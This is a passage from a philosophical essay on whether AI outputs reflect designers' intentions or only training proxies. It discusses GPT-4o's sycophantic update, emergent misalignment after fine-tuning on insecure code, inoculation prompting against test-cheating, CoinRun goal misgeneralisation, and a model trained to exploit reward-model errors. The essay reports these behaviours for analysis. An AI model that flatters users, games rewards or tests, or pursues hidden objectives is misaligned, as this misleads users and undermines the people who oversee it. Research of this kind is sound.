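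Dennett draws the more radical conclusion that no deeper fact settles what the sensor's state means, or what human thoughts mean. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to guard the sleeping capsule. The robot makes its own plans and alliances, some of which may go against its builder's interests. Many philosophers would say that its plans have only the meaning they derive from the builder. Dennett argues that our thoughts have derived meaning too, because natural selection built us as survival machines for our genes. Natural selection left no record of what each part of us is for, and he concludes that when two accounts of a part's function are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is right.

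Dennett doesn't think a maker's word settles the matter either. Someone may sincerely set out to make a watch and end up with a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. He thinks we usually do better to judge what a thing is for by what it does well.

This counts against the idea that a thing has one true function, but it is a weaker objection to the relation between a thing and its makers. There may be no answer to whether the sensor in Panama is *really* for quarters, but it is still true that American engineers built it to accept quarters and that the franchise holder chose it to accept quarter-balboas. Dennett's view of human thoughts also applies to makers, so some of their intentions may have no definite content. For example, the engineers may never have considered quarter-balboas, though they certainly didn't build the sensor to accept buttons.

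### Purposes for language models

Nobody at the company had "Canberra" in mind when they trained the assistant, but Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that general intentions are enough for the name in its answer to refer to the city. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank sends an automatic message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, though no employee was thinking of either.

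Wheeler is answering people who say that a language model's outputs are neither true nor false, and that we read meaning into them as soothsayers did with sheep's livers. Steffen Koch had replied that the names a model uses refer because training connects them to the people who used those names before. Wheeler thinks this misdescribes training, which uses people's sentences only as data about which words follow which, just as someone could count how often Kant wrote "and" without knowing what Kant meant.

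Wheeler's alternative begins with a thermostat that displays a temperature of 70.3°F. The thermostat has no intentions, but its makers designed it to state the temperature, so what it displays can be true or false. Similarly, ChatGPT's designers built it to give true and relevant answers. On this view, when the random program that prints city names prints "Canberra", its output isn't true, because nobody built the program to state anything. Wheeler says the same of a language model that came into existence by accident.

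The thermostat's makers, however, connected its display to a sensor and knew how the connection worked, whereas no designer connected the word "Canberra" to the city. Wheeler would reply that training on human writing did this for them, and he claims that design intentions create a competent user of language only when they succeed. In that case, the intentions give truth-values to outputs only if training has also produced the right sort of system. His account of training also relies partly on ChatGPT's answers when he asked how it worked. He grants that it can't introspect and treats its answers as summaries of public documents, but such summaries are weak support for the claim that training preserves no link to earlier uses of a name.

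*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, gives users a larger role. It proposes that an AI system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. On this view, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if developers trained it only to predict text.

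A part of the network gets its function from what it contributes to the function of the whole. Hurshman (2024) had argued that engineers can't confer functions on parts whose workings they don't understand. The author replies that the Romans did so with their concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates made it survive.

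The abstract gives a mainly practical reason for preferring deployment functions to selected ones. Both kinds set a standard that a part can fail to meet, but researchers who study the insides of models usually want to predict failures and improve performance on current tasks. The author thinks that what training once favoured matters little for this. It may matter more than that, because if raters rewarded whatever sounded convincing, we should expect false answers on subjects where raters are easy to mislead. It is also unclear how a part could malfunction if it has its function only by contributing. A mineral that never formed plates made no such contribution. To say that it should have, we might point to the same mineral in other batches of concrete, but if developers trained a network only once, there are no other training runs to compare it with.

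Deployment functions also don't depend on training. If a company put the chance network to work answering questions, the network would have that function immediately. Its answers would be related to the people who deployed it, but training wouldn't have created that relation. Derived proper functions are more useful to a defender of training, because they require the designers' intention to have helped produce the assistant, which it did through training.

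### When designers want truth and raters reward approval

Suppose the designers want true answers, but the raters reward answers they like. An answer that praises a plan to live on lemon juice does what training selected for, but not what the designers intended.

The same thing can have one function from selection and another from its designer's intentions. A breeder may want healthy dogs but breed only from those that win at shows. If judges like flat faces, flat faces will spread. A champion that can hardly breathe then has what the breeder selected for, the ability to win shows, but isn't the healthy dog the breeder wanted.

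Artiga prefers a single notion of function that combines intention and selection. In a paradigm case, people have reproduced a type of object partly because it has a certain effect, and someone in control of a particular object of that type also designs, makes or uses it for that effect. He combines the two because intentions alone leave out effects that nobody planned, such as a totem pole's strengthening of a group's identity, while selection alone leaves out first specimens and things that have never worked, such as amulets against the evil eye. He developed the theory for ordinary artefacts, but if we extend it to the assistant, neither truth nor approval is a paradigm function, because each has only one of the two sources.

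He objects to a rival theory on which a hammer has two functions, both of them driving nails. The second function does seem redundant in that case. But when the sources of the two functions conflict, we need both to describe what has happened, because the same answer succeeds by one standard and fails by the other.

Designers can't give an assistant a function just by wanting it to have one, even though makers can give an amulet a function that it could never perform. An intention guides what people do, whereas a hope need not. The amulet's maker shaped and painted it to ward off the evil eye. A company might hope that its assistant will bring about world peace, but that isn't the assistant's function, because nobody chose the training data or wrote the raters' instructions for that purpose.

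Imagine two companies that both say they want true answers. The first tells its raters to check facts and retrains its assistant when it finds errors in testing. The second asks its raters only which answer they prefer. Suppose the two assistants give the same answers to 100 test questions, and 85 are true, since people often prefer the truth when they recognise it.

The first assistant has the function of telling the truth, because its designers' wish for truth guided the steps that produced it, and the function of pleasing raters, because training kept whatever they scored highly. Its 15 false answers are failures to do what its designers built it to do. The second assistant's only function is to please raters. Its designers hoped it would tell the truth, and 85 of its answers are true. If the companies had wanted something other than truth, the first would have trained its assistant differently,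 but the second would have trained its assistant the same way.

Many companies probably fall between these two. Raters who try to follow instructions about accuracy can check the capital of Australia in seconds, but they may have to guess whether a long medical answer is right. The designers' wish for true answers then influences training much more on capital cities than on medicine, where it may have little effect.

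## The objection that outputs depend on proxies, not intentions

A critic can object that the procedure that changes the weights uses only the scores, not the designers' wish for truth, even for questions about capital cities, where raters can easily check the answers.

### What reaches the weights

Each training step changes the network according to a loss computed from the proxy, and the designers' intentions do not enter that calculation. Two companies with opposite intentions would therefore end up with identical networks if they happened to use the same scores, starting weights, questions and random seed.

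In its simplest form, the chain from intention to output is

D → S → R → θ → Y

Here D is the designers' intention, S is the specification, R is the proxy (such as raters' scores), θ is the weights and Y is an output. Each arrow means that one thing influences the next. The objection is that R screens off D from Y:

P(Y | R, D) = P(Y | R)

The vertical bar means "given". Once we know the proxy, learning the intention as well doesn't change the probability of any output.

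A prescription works in the same way. If a doctor means to write 5 milligrams but writes 50, the patient gets 50. Once we know what she wrote, learning what she had in mind doesn't help us predict which pills the pharmacist will hand over.

The critic can therefore accept that training creates a real relation, but say that it holds between outputs and the proxy scores. On this view, we add any relation between outputs and what the designers wanted by comparing the two.

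The formula holds only if the intention affects the output solely through R. In practice, designers also choose the starting network, the training questions and when to stop training, and after training they can put written instructions before the user's question. But the critic can count all of these as part of R. The formula is then hard to deny, because the computers that train and run the network receive nothing else from the designers.

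### How much of the intention gets through

Suppose a company training an assistant is equally likely to want any one of four things: true answers, answers that experts endorse, pleased users, or users who come back. It would reward high scores from experts if it wanted true or expert-endorsed answers, and thumbs-up ratings from users if it wanted pleased or returning users. When a user asks whether it is safe to live on lemon juice, experts' scores favour "no" and thumbs-up ratings favour "yes". Whichever reward the company uses, the trained assistant gives the favoured answer 90 per cent of the time.

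| What the company wants | Reward it uses | Probability before the answer | Probability after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Experts' scores | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Answers that experts endorse | Experts' scores | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Pleased users | Thumbs-up ratings | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Users who come back | Thumbs-up ratings | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Four equally likely intentions amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. After a "no", the remaining uncertainty is

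2 × 0.45 × log₂(1/0.45) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 1.04 + 0.43 = 1.47 bits

A "yes" also leaves 1.47 bits of uncertainty about the intention. The mutual information between intention and answer is therefore 2 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits. The answer also carries 0.53 bits about which of the two rewards the company used, so all of its information about the intention comes through the reward. If we know that the company used experts' scores, a "no" leaves truth and endorsement equally likely.

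This is an instance of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. For any chain D → R → Y,

I(D; Y) ≤ I(R; Y) and I(D; Y) ≤ I(D; R)

where I(D; Y) is the mutual information between D and Y. Each step in a chain can lose information about where the chain began, but no step can add any.

The theorem limits what better training can achieve. Even if the assistant followed its reward perfectly, its answers would carry only 1 of the 2 bits about the intention, because the company chose a reward that suited two intentions equally well. If one in five companies chose the reward that didn't suit its intention, the imperfect assistant's answer would still carry 0.53 bits about the reward but only about 0.17 bits about the intention.

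### Causes that work through something else

A defender can reply that the designers' intention is still a cause of the outputs, because causes often work through intermediate steps. If a doctor means to prescribe 50 milligrams and writes "50", that intention is one of the causes of the patient getting 50, even though the pharmacist responds only to the writing.

An AI system's outputs can depend on its designers' intentions even if a proxy screens those intentions off, meaning that once we know the proxy, also knowing the intentions doesn't help us predict the outputs. Air pressure screens off a barometer's reading from a storm in the same way, but the causal structure is different. Pressure influences both the reading and the storm, whereas the proxy stands between the intention and the output. Interventions distinguish the two cases. Forcing the barometer's needle down doesn't bring a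 storm, but changing what designers want, and letting them choose a reward accordingly, can change what an assistant answers.

The critic's argument would also rule out a relation between the outputs and the proxy, because the weights screen off the scores from the outputs just as the scores screen off the intention. If outputs could be related only to things that nothing screens off, they would be related to the weights but not to the proxy.

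The defender's reply assumes, however, that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Lewis made this true by definition when he counted any chain of dependences as causation. Several philosophers have since described chains where this seems false, and training could contain similar ones.

In a case that Christopher Hitchcock discussed in 2001, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved his life, but it sounds wrong to say that the boulder saved his life. Suppose a company wants its assistant to promote its vitamin pills. A safety reviewer hears about this and tells raters to mark down unsupported health claims, and the assistant learns to say that nobody can live on lemon juice. The company's wish led to the stricter scoring, which led to the answer, but ordinary training would have produced the same answer without the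 wish.

In an example Ned Hall gave in 2000, a railway engineer throws a switch that sends a train down one track instead of another. The tracks rejoin before the station, so the train arrives either way. Similarly, a company that wants truth might hire one rating agency, while a company that wants popularity would hire another. If both agencies ask raters which answer they prefer, the choice of agency makes no difference to the assistant.

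L. A. Paul, also in 2000, imagined someone who breaks her right wrist while skiing, writes a paper with her left hand and gets it published. The accident explains why she wrote with her left hand, but the journal accepted the paper for its content. Paul concluded that causation relates aspects of events, such as the writing's being left-handed, rather than whole events. Designers' wish for truth could similarly affect an aspect of the proxy that is irrelevant to the assistant's outputs. They might label the raters' top button "most accurate" when raters press it for whichever answer they like. The wish explains the label, but the assistant is affected only by which answers the raters choose.

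Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from such cases. Hall later distinguished producing an effect from making a difference to it, and thought that production passes along causal chains while difference-making need not. Difference-making is more useful here, because the case for a real relation began from the claim that the outputs would have been different if the objective had been different. The defender should therefore test the whole chain at once, by changing the intention, letting everything after it respond, and checking whether the outputs change.

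If two intentions d and d′ would lead to the same proxy, they fail this test:

if R(d) = R(d′), then Y(do d) − Y(do d′) = 0

Suppose that halfway through training the head of a company decides that she cares only about pleasing users, but tells nobody. The raters go on checking facts, and the finished assistant is the same as if she hadn't changed her mind. In the example with four intentions, the assistant's "no" depends on the company's wanting true answers *rather than pleased users*, but not on its wanting true answers *rather than expert endorsement*, because the company would use experts' scores if it wanted either of those.

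The defender can therefore claim a real relation between the outputs and the designers' intention when a different intention would have led to a different proxy. Otherwise, the critic is right that the outputs depend only on the proxy.

### Designers who watch the outputs

The argument so far assumes that the designers' intention affects training only once, when they choose the proxy. But companies usually look at what a model produces and adjust its training if they don't like it, so their intention also affects each new proxy.

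Suppose the experts who score an assistant's answers share a mistaken belief about a diet, and the assistant learns to repeat it. Designers who want true answers and discover the mistake will tell the experts to check newer trials, while designers who want expert endorsement will leave the scoring alone, so two intentions that used to produce the same assistant will now produce different ones.

If enough corrections of this kind gave each of the four intentions its own reward, the outputs could carry much more information about what the company wants. Suppose a question has four possible answers and each reward favours a different one. The assistant gives the answer favoured by the reward it was trained on 90 per cent of the time and splits the other 10 per cent equally among the rest. Its answer then carries about 1.37 bits about the intention, up from 0.53. This is consistent with the data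 processing inequality because the extra information comes from the designers' new decisions about the proxy, not from further processing of the old one. The final proxy still screens off the intention from the outputs, but it reflects the intention more accurately.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

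OpenAI trains such models with a combination of reward signals, which measure, for example, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the company thought the new signal had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

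OpenAI's stated aims hadn't changed. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the proxy had changed, and the outputs changed with it, as the critic would expect. The evidence for this explanation is limited, though, because OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared.

Tests before the launch didn't stop it. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. Part of the problem was that the user trial counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just begun to use as a reward signal, so designers could learn little from the trial that the proxy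 didn't already reflect. The expert testers were a more independent check because they compared the model with what OpenAI wanted, not with what users had clicked.

The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither step involved retraining. OpenAI's intention affected what users saw, first through the instructions and then through its choice of which weights to run. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in later training, which would revise the proxy itself.

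The episode supports the defender's reply, because OpenAI saw outputs it didn't want and changed them. But designers can correct only what they can detect. Many people can recognise flattery when they look for it, whereas a subtle error in a long medical answer may get past the raters, the company's own testers and the patient. Suppose an assistant gives 15 false answers in a test and its designers can recognise 10 of them. They can train it to correct those 10, but the other 5 will probably remain. Designers who wanted true answers would make the same corrections as designers who only wanted answers they couldn't fault, so the outputs wouldn't depend on which of these the designers wanted.

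### Putting the purpose into words

Designers can also state a purpose in the text that a model learns from. If stating it changes what the model learns, then the weights may depend on the designers' purposes, contrary to the objection.

The best-known evidence comes from Betley and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned language models on coding requests paired with responses that contained undisclosed security flaws that the users hadn't asked for. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. For example, they praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, a later study, notes that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

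Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting flawed code, such as teaching a course on secure coding. These models didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. Since both insecure-code datasets contained the same responses, the difference must have come from the requests. The researchers suggested that an educational reason explains the code without implying malice on the assistant's part.

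Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that this protection was incomplete. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the educational version and asked each one eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. Almost none of the answers were misaligned when the questions were in their usual form, but 7.1 per cent were when the researchers added text about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. The effect didn't clearly extend to GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time with the added text. In GPT-4.1, at least, the stated reason seems to have confined much of the bad behaviour to requests that resembled the training data.

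Two other groups independently turned this kind of effect into a technique, which they call inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the behaviour they don't want, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 answers to simple maths problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with an instruction to respond in Spanish, the trained model gave 75 per cent of its answers in English capitals when told only to be helpful and concise. When the instruction was to use capitals, 96 per cent of its answers were in Spanish without them. The model thus learned different habits from the same answers, depending on the training instruction. The results also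 varied with the wording of the test. When told only to be helpful, the model trained with the Spanish instruction used English capitals in just 35 per cent of its answers.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a more practical problem. They trained models on programs that passed one visible test by returning the expected result but failed on other inputs. They added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". The resulting models cheated less and solved more problems correctly than models trained without such instructions. With two of the four instructions, they did better than the original model, although every program in the training data was a cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse. The method also reduced one model's reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant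 reviews, another's tendency to agree with users' wrong answers in maths, and the abusiveness of a third model's replies to Reddit posts.

They offer a rough mathematical explanation. Suppose we can measure how strongly a model shows a trait, such as cheating on tests. Let T* be its level in the training responses, and let T₀(s) be the level in the untrained model when it receives instruction s. The change in ordinary use, without the instruction, is then

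ΔT = k (T* − T₀(s))

where k is the share of the learned change that carries over when the instruction is absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training programs cheat at a level of 100 and the original model cheats at a level of 5. Training without an instruction closes the whole gap of 95. If an instruction to cheat raises the original model's level to 60, training has a gap of only 40 to close. If half of that change carries over to ordinary use, the trait rises by only 20. The instruction has accounted for much of the behaviour in advance, so training changes the model less.

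This predicts that the more an instruction brings out a trait before training, the better it will suppress that trait afterwards. Wichers and colleagues found this correlation in four of the five cases they checked, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case, the coding model Qwen 2, doesn't fit because none of the instructions made it cheat before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterwards.

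### Purposes or text about purposes?

These experiments changed what the training text said but not what anyone wanted. No one was teaching the course that the requests mentioned, and whichever version the researchers used, they wanted to find out how the models would turn out. So the experiments can show that the outputs depended on words describing a purpose, but they can't show that the outputs depended on anyone having that purpose.

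The meaning of the instruction seems to matter. Tan and colleagues found that inoculation against broad misalignment worked if the instruction said that the model's code often contains subtle errors, but not if a similar instruction said only that users often ask for code. But meaning doesn't always explain the results. When they trained a model on number sequences from a teacher that loved owls, an instruction about hating owls stopped it from learning the preference, while one about loving birds didn't. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Training with this instruction usually kept the model from calling itself Hitler in tests without an instruction. But when they later instructed it *never* to adopt an unexpected character, it called itself Hitler at substantial rates.

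An instruction's effect also depends on what the model has already learned. Tan and colleagues trained a model to answer in German with the instruction "You are Alice." The instruction stopped the habit from spreading to other characters only if earlier training had taught the model that Alice speaks German. Without that training, the instruction had no such effect, even though the researchers had the same reason for including it.

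Stated purposes are therefore best understood as part of what designers put into training, like scores. They can carry more detail about an intention than a score can, which should interest anyone defending the real relation. But once the words are fixed, the purpose behind them has no further effect on the weights, so the words screen off the purpose as scores do.

In inoculation prompting, developers add a training instruction that asks for code that cheats, because they want a model that doesn't cheat. If the method works, the model's outputs depend on that intention, since developers who wanted cheating would have had no reason to add the instruction. The relation between the outputs and the intention is therefore real, even though the developers asked for the opposite of what they wanted.

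### Is the chain of intentions unbroken?

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that human intention runs from the design of an AI system to its outputs. His concern is legal responsibility. On his account, every machine-learning system begins with an objective function (a loss or reward) that a human has specified, and choosing it is the "founding intentional act". Further intentions come from the developers who select data and train the model, the companies that deploy it, the users who write prompts and the people with a duty to watch for harm. He distinguishes a goal, which the function encodes, from an intention, which is the human act of choosing and endorsing that goal.

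Hilbert calls the chain from objective function to output "unbroken by design". He says that only a system that replaced its own objective with one not traceable to any human input would break it, and that no existing system can do this. He thinks the chain holds even when outputs are unpredictable, because developers choose a distribution of outputs without choosing the words that a particular user sees, just as someone who makes a fair die chooses the probabilities but not the result of any roll.

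He is right that a choice can still influence the output when later steps come between them. His layers also include influences that a simple chain through the reward leaves out. For instance, when OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's instructions on that Sunday night, its intention affected the outputs without going through the reward.

But outputs can depend on an unbroken chain of choices without reflecting what anyone wanted. One of Hilbert's own examples is an algorithm that helped decide which patients received extra care. It was biased against Black patients because its designers had used past healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs. They chose this proxy deliberately, and it influenced every later result. If they wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, though, much of that intention was lost when they chose the proxy. By the data processing inequality, no later calculation based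 on the proxy alone could have recovered what was lost.

Hilbert accepts that the chain can be "more or less attenuated". In some cases, however, outputs do not depend on a particular intention at all, even though no machine has rewritten its objective. The company that hopes for truth but asks raters only which answer they prefer has deliberately chosen its reward. Its assistant's answers depend on that choice but not on its hope for truth.

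The reversed sign in OpenAI's early experiment is a harder case for Hilbert, because nobody chose the objective that the model learned from. An engineer deliberately edited the code, but didn't intend to reward text that people disliked. Hilbert says we should ask under what description an act was intentional. The edit wasn't intentional under the description "rewarding what people dislike", so the founding intention and the function that guided training had different contents.

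This need not undermine his conclusions about liability. He holds that a company can be responsible for a kind of harm that its decisions made foreseeable, even if nobody intended the particular output. That requires the harm to depend on what the company did, which is easier to establish than dependence on what it intended.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that an AI system's objectives emerge from a mixture of its training, instructions, prompts and accumulated memories that no human fully controls or observes. This is compatible with much of what Hilbert says about choices, since people can choose every part of the mixture without choosing the combined effect. This seems to have happened with GPT-4o, where each change looked beneficial by itself. The flattering answers depended on OpenAI's decision to reward users' ratings, but OpenAI had written in its own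 specification that the model should avoid sycophancy.

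## The objection that training history does not fix what the outputs track

In training, the answers that earned GPT-4o good ratings pleased users, agreed with them and led someone to click thumbs-up. The record of ratings fits all three descriptions. So even someone who accepts that outputs are related to a proxy rather than an intention can ask what the proxy rewarded. If the facts about training fit several candidates equally well, it is indeterminate which one the outputs are related to, and an observer may have to choose.

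### The frog and the sorting toy

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with animals. A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. On a selected-effect theory, its detector is for whatever explains why past frogs kept it. Jerry Fodor supposed, for the sake of argument, that in the frog's surroundings the flies and the small, dark, moving things are the same objects. Snapping at flies would then have helped past frogs exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things. But a frog that snaps at a pellet makes a mistake if its detector is for flies, and doesn't if it is for small, dark, moving things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Fodor's argument, if what the frog's state represents depends on how we choose to describe the detector's function, then nature doesn't determine what it represents.

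The philosopher Elliott Sober's 1984 distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* seems to help. He described a toy in which balls of several sizes fall through a series of discs, each with smaller holes than the one above. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. Sober said that there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones, because balls get through by being small, and a small red ball would get through too.

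This settles some cases in training. Suppose that all the true answers raters saw happened to use British spelling, and that the raters checked only the facts. Training then selected answers with British spelling, but it selected them for being true. The two properties always went together, as in the toy, but only truth affected the scores.

The frog is a harder case because both properties affected the outcome. The fly's size, colour and movement made the frog snap, and its food value kept the frog alive. Artiga notes in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that philosophers often appeal to Sober's distinction here, but he thinks it can't solve the problem.

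The distinction also doesn't help when two dispositions lead to the same results in training, because selection then favours neither. Suppose one network is disposed to give true answers and another to give whatever answers its raters believe. If the raters make no mistakes about the training questions, the two networks give the same answers and get the same scores, like two kinds of ball that fit the holes equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a situation like this "goal-environment ambiguity". Two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but to different behaviour elsewhere, so training may produce a system that pursues the wrong one.

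### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a case like this with a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only points available. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent, the network that chose the moves, learned to get there reliably. Both "reach the coin" and "go right" fitted its training equally well.

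The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently, and agents trained with other random seeds did the same. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, since a coin often lies in the path of a player heading right. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

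Sober's question has a clear answer for the reward. The program gave points for touching the coin, and without a coin the agent would have received none at the wall. But suppose the programmers had instead given 10 points for reaching that spot and left the coin there as decoration. With the same seed and levels, the agent would have received the same points at the same moments and ended up with the same weights. So its behaviour depends on being rewarded for reaching the coin rather than for standing still, but not on being rewarded for reaching the coin rather than for reaching the place where it lay.

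The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to distinguish two ways a model can go wrong. The first is that the reward is a poor stand-in for what people want. In another experiment the report describes, training on people's feedback made AI systems more persuasive to the people judging their answers, but no more accurate. The second is that the model learns something else even though the reward is for exactly the right thing, as the agent did in CoinRun.

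Varying the coin's position during training separates reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents much better at reaching it, and that more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could later find coins anywhere in the level. But separating two goals in the training data doesn't always change what an agent learns. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

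The CoinRun agent also had two parts that learned to track different things. An "actor" chose the moves, while a "critic" estimated how many points would follow, and training used these estimates to improve the actor. The critic's estimates tracked the end wall. They were highest when the agent was touching it, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The actor's moves tracked the direction instead. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it got there.

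Langosco and colleagues define the objective an agent appears to pursue in terms of an inference from its behaviour. An observer starts with a probability for each possible objective and revises it after watching the agent's path, τ. For two objectives R₁ and R₂, their definition implies

P(R₁ | τ) / P(R₂ | τ) = [P(τ | R₁) / P(τ | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks "reach the coin" is nine times as likely as "go right". On the training levels both objectives predict the same paths, so the first fraction on the right is 1, and after a million levels the odds are still 9 to 1. Now suppose the coin is moved, and that an agent pursuing it would run past it 5 per cent of the time, while one going right would do so 50 per cent of the time. Seeing the agent run past the coin once multiplies the odds by 0.1, which makes them 0.9 to 1. Seeing this a second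 time makes them about 11 to 1 in favour of "go right".

An observer who sees only the training levels ends up concluding what they assumed at the start. This is the best case for saying that an interpreter determines what the outputs track. However, the agent was already disposed to run past a moved coin before anyone moved one, and that disposition was definite even though the observer didn't know about it.

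In a parallel case, Betley and colleagues trained language models on insecure code, and the models then misbehaved broadly. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses this result alongside goal misgeneralisation. The training responses fitted both "write flawed code when asked for code" and "harm the user". Adding a legitimate reason to the requests worked somewhat like moving the coin, because it gave the model examples of flawed code written without malice.

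### A hundred runs with one objective

Changing the random seed can also show what an objective leaves undetermined. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that turned BERT's output into a verdict.

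On ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the questions on average. The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that answers yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first will get this wrong. On questions of this type, the models scored between 0 and 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

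Ordinary examples were evidently consistent with both the shortcut and some sensitivity to grammar. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that the same models lie in separate "basins", regions of possible weights where the loss is low, depending on whether they relied on the shortcut or did better. The two groups therefore differed internally, even though they shared an objective and scored nearly the same on ordinary examples.

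McCoy and colleagues found that the objective and the data don't fix how a model responds to every sentence without the seed. A complete record of one run, including its seed and every update, does fix the final weights, and therefore the model's response to any sentence. The objection is therefore about the objective and the data, which are the parts of the history that people cite when they say what a model was trained *for*.

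More recent work has repeated the comparison with models that generate text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, so that each of five model sizes had ten runs with different random seeds. They identified some of the runs as outliers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared different seeds of a model with 14 million weights. The model's ability to identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word developed in much the same way in every run, but the components most important for it were in different layers. So models can behave alike while using different mechanisms, and the reverse is also possible.

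Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far runs disagree about the next word. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities that two runs give each possible word, and the result is in bits. If one run gives "Canberra" 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(1.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.25), or about 0.33 bits. It would be 0 if the runs agreed exactly.

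Fehlauer and colleagues found that training runs first became more alike, then moved apart. Larger models later converged again, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was better for common words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words and words with more content. This gives some reason to expect less variation among bigger models, though the reason is perhaps weakest for words like "Canberra". But average agreement about the next word doesn't show that models would agree on a test like HANS, where McCoy and colleagues' models differed despite agreeing very well on other questions.

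### A model trained to exploit its reward

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an objective and tested how broadly the model pursued it. They first trained the model on documents describing errors in reward models, the scoring models that stand in for human raters. According to these documents, for instance, reward models favour recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these errors but not others. The model exploited the other errors too, although training had never rewarded it for doing so.

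The rewarded examples fitted both a list of separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and one general rule, to do whatever reward models score highly. The model also exploited the held-out errors, which favours the general rule. This result suggests that the outputs tracked the proxy rather than the designers' intention to give users helpful answers. They tracked the proxy as the documents described it, since no actual score had taught the model to exploit the held-out errors.

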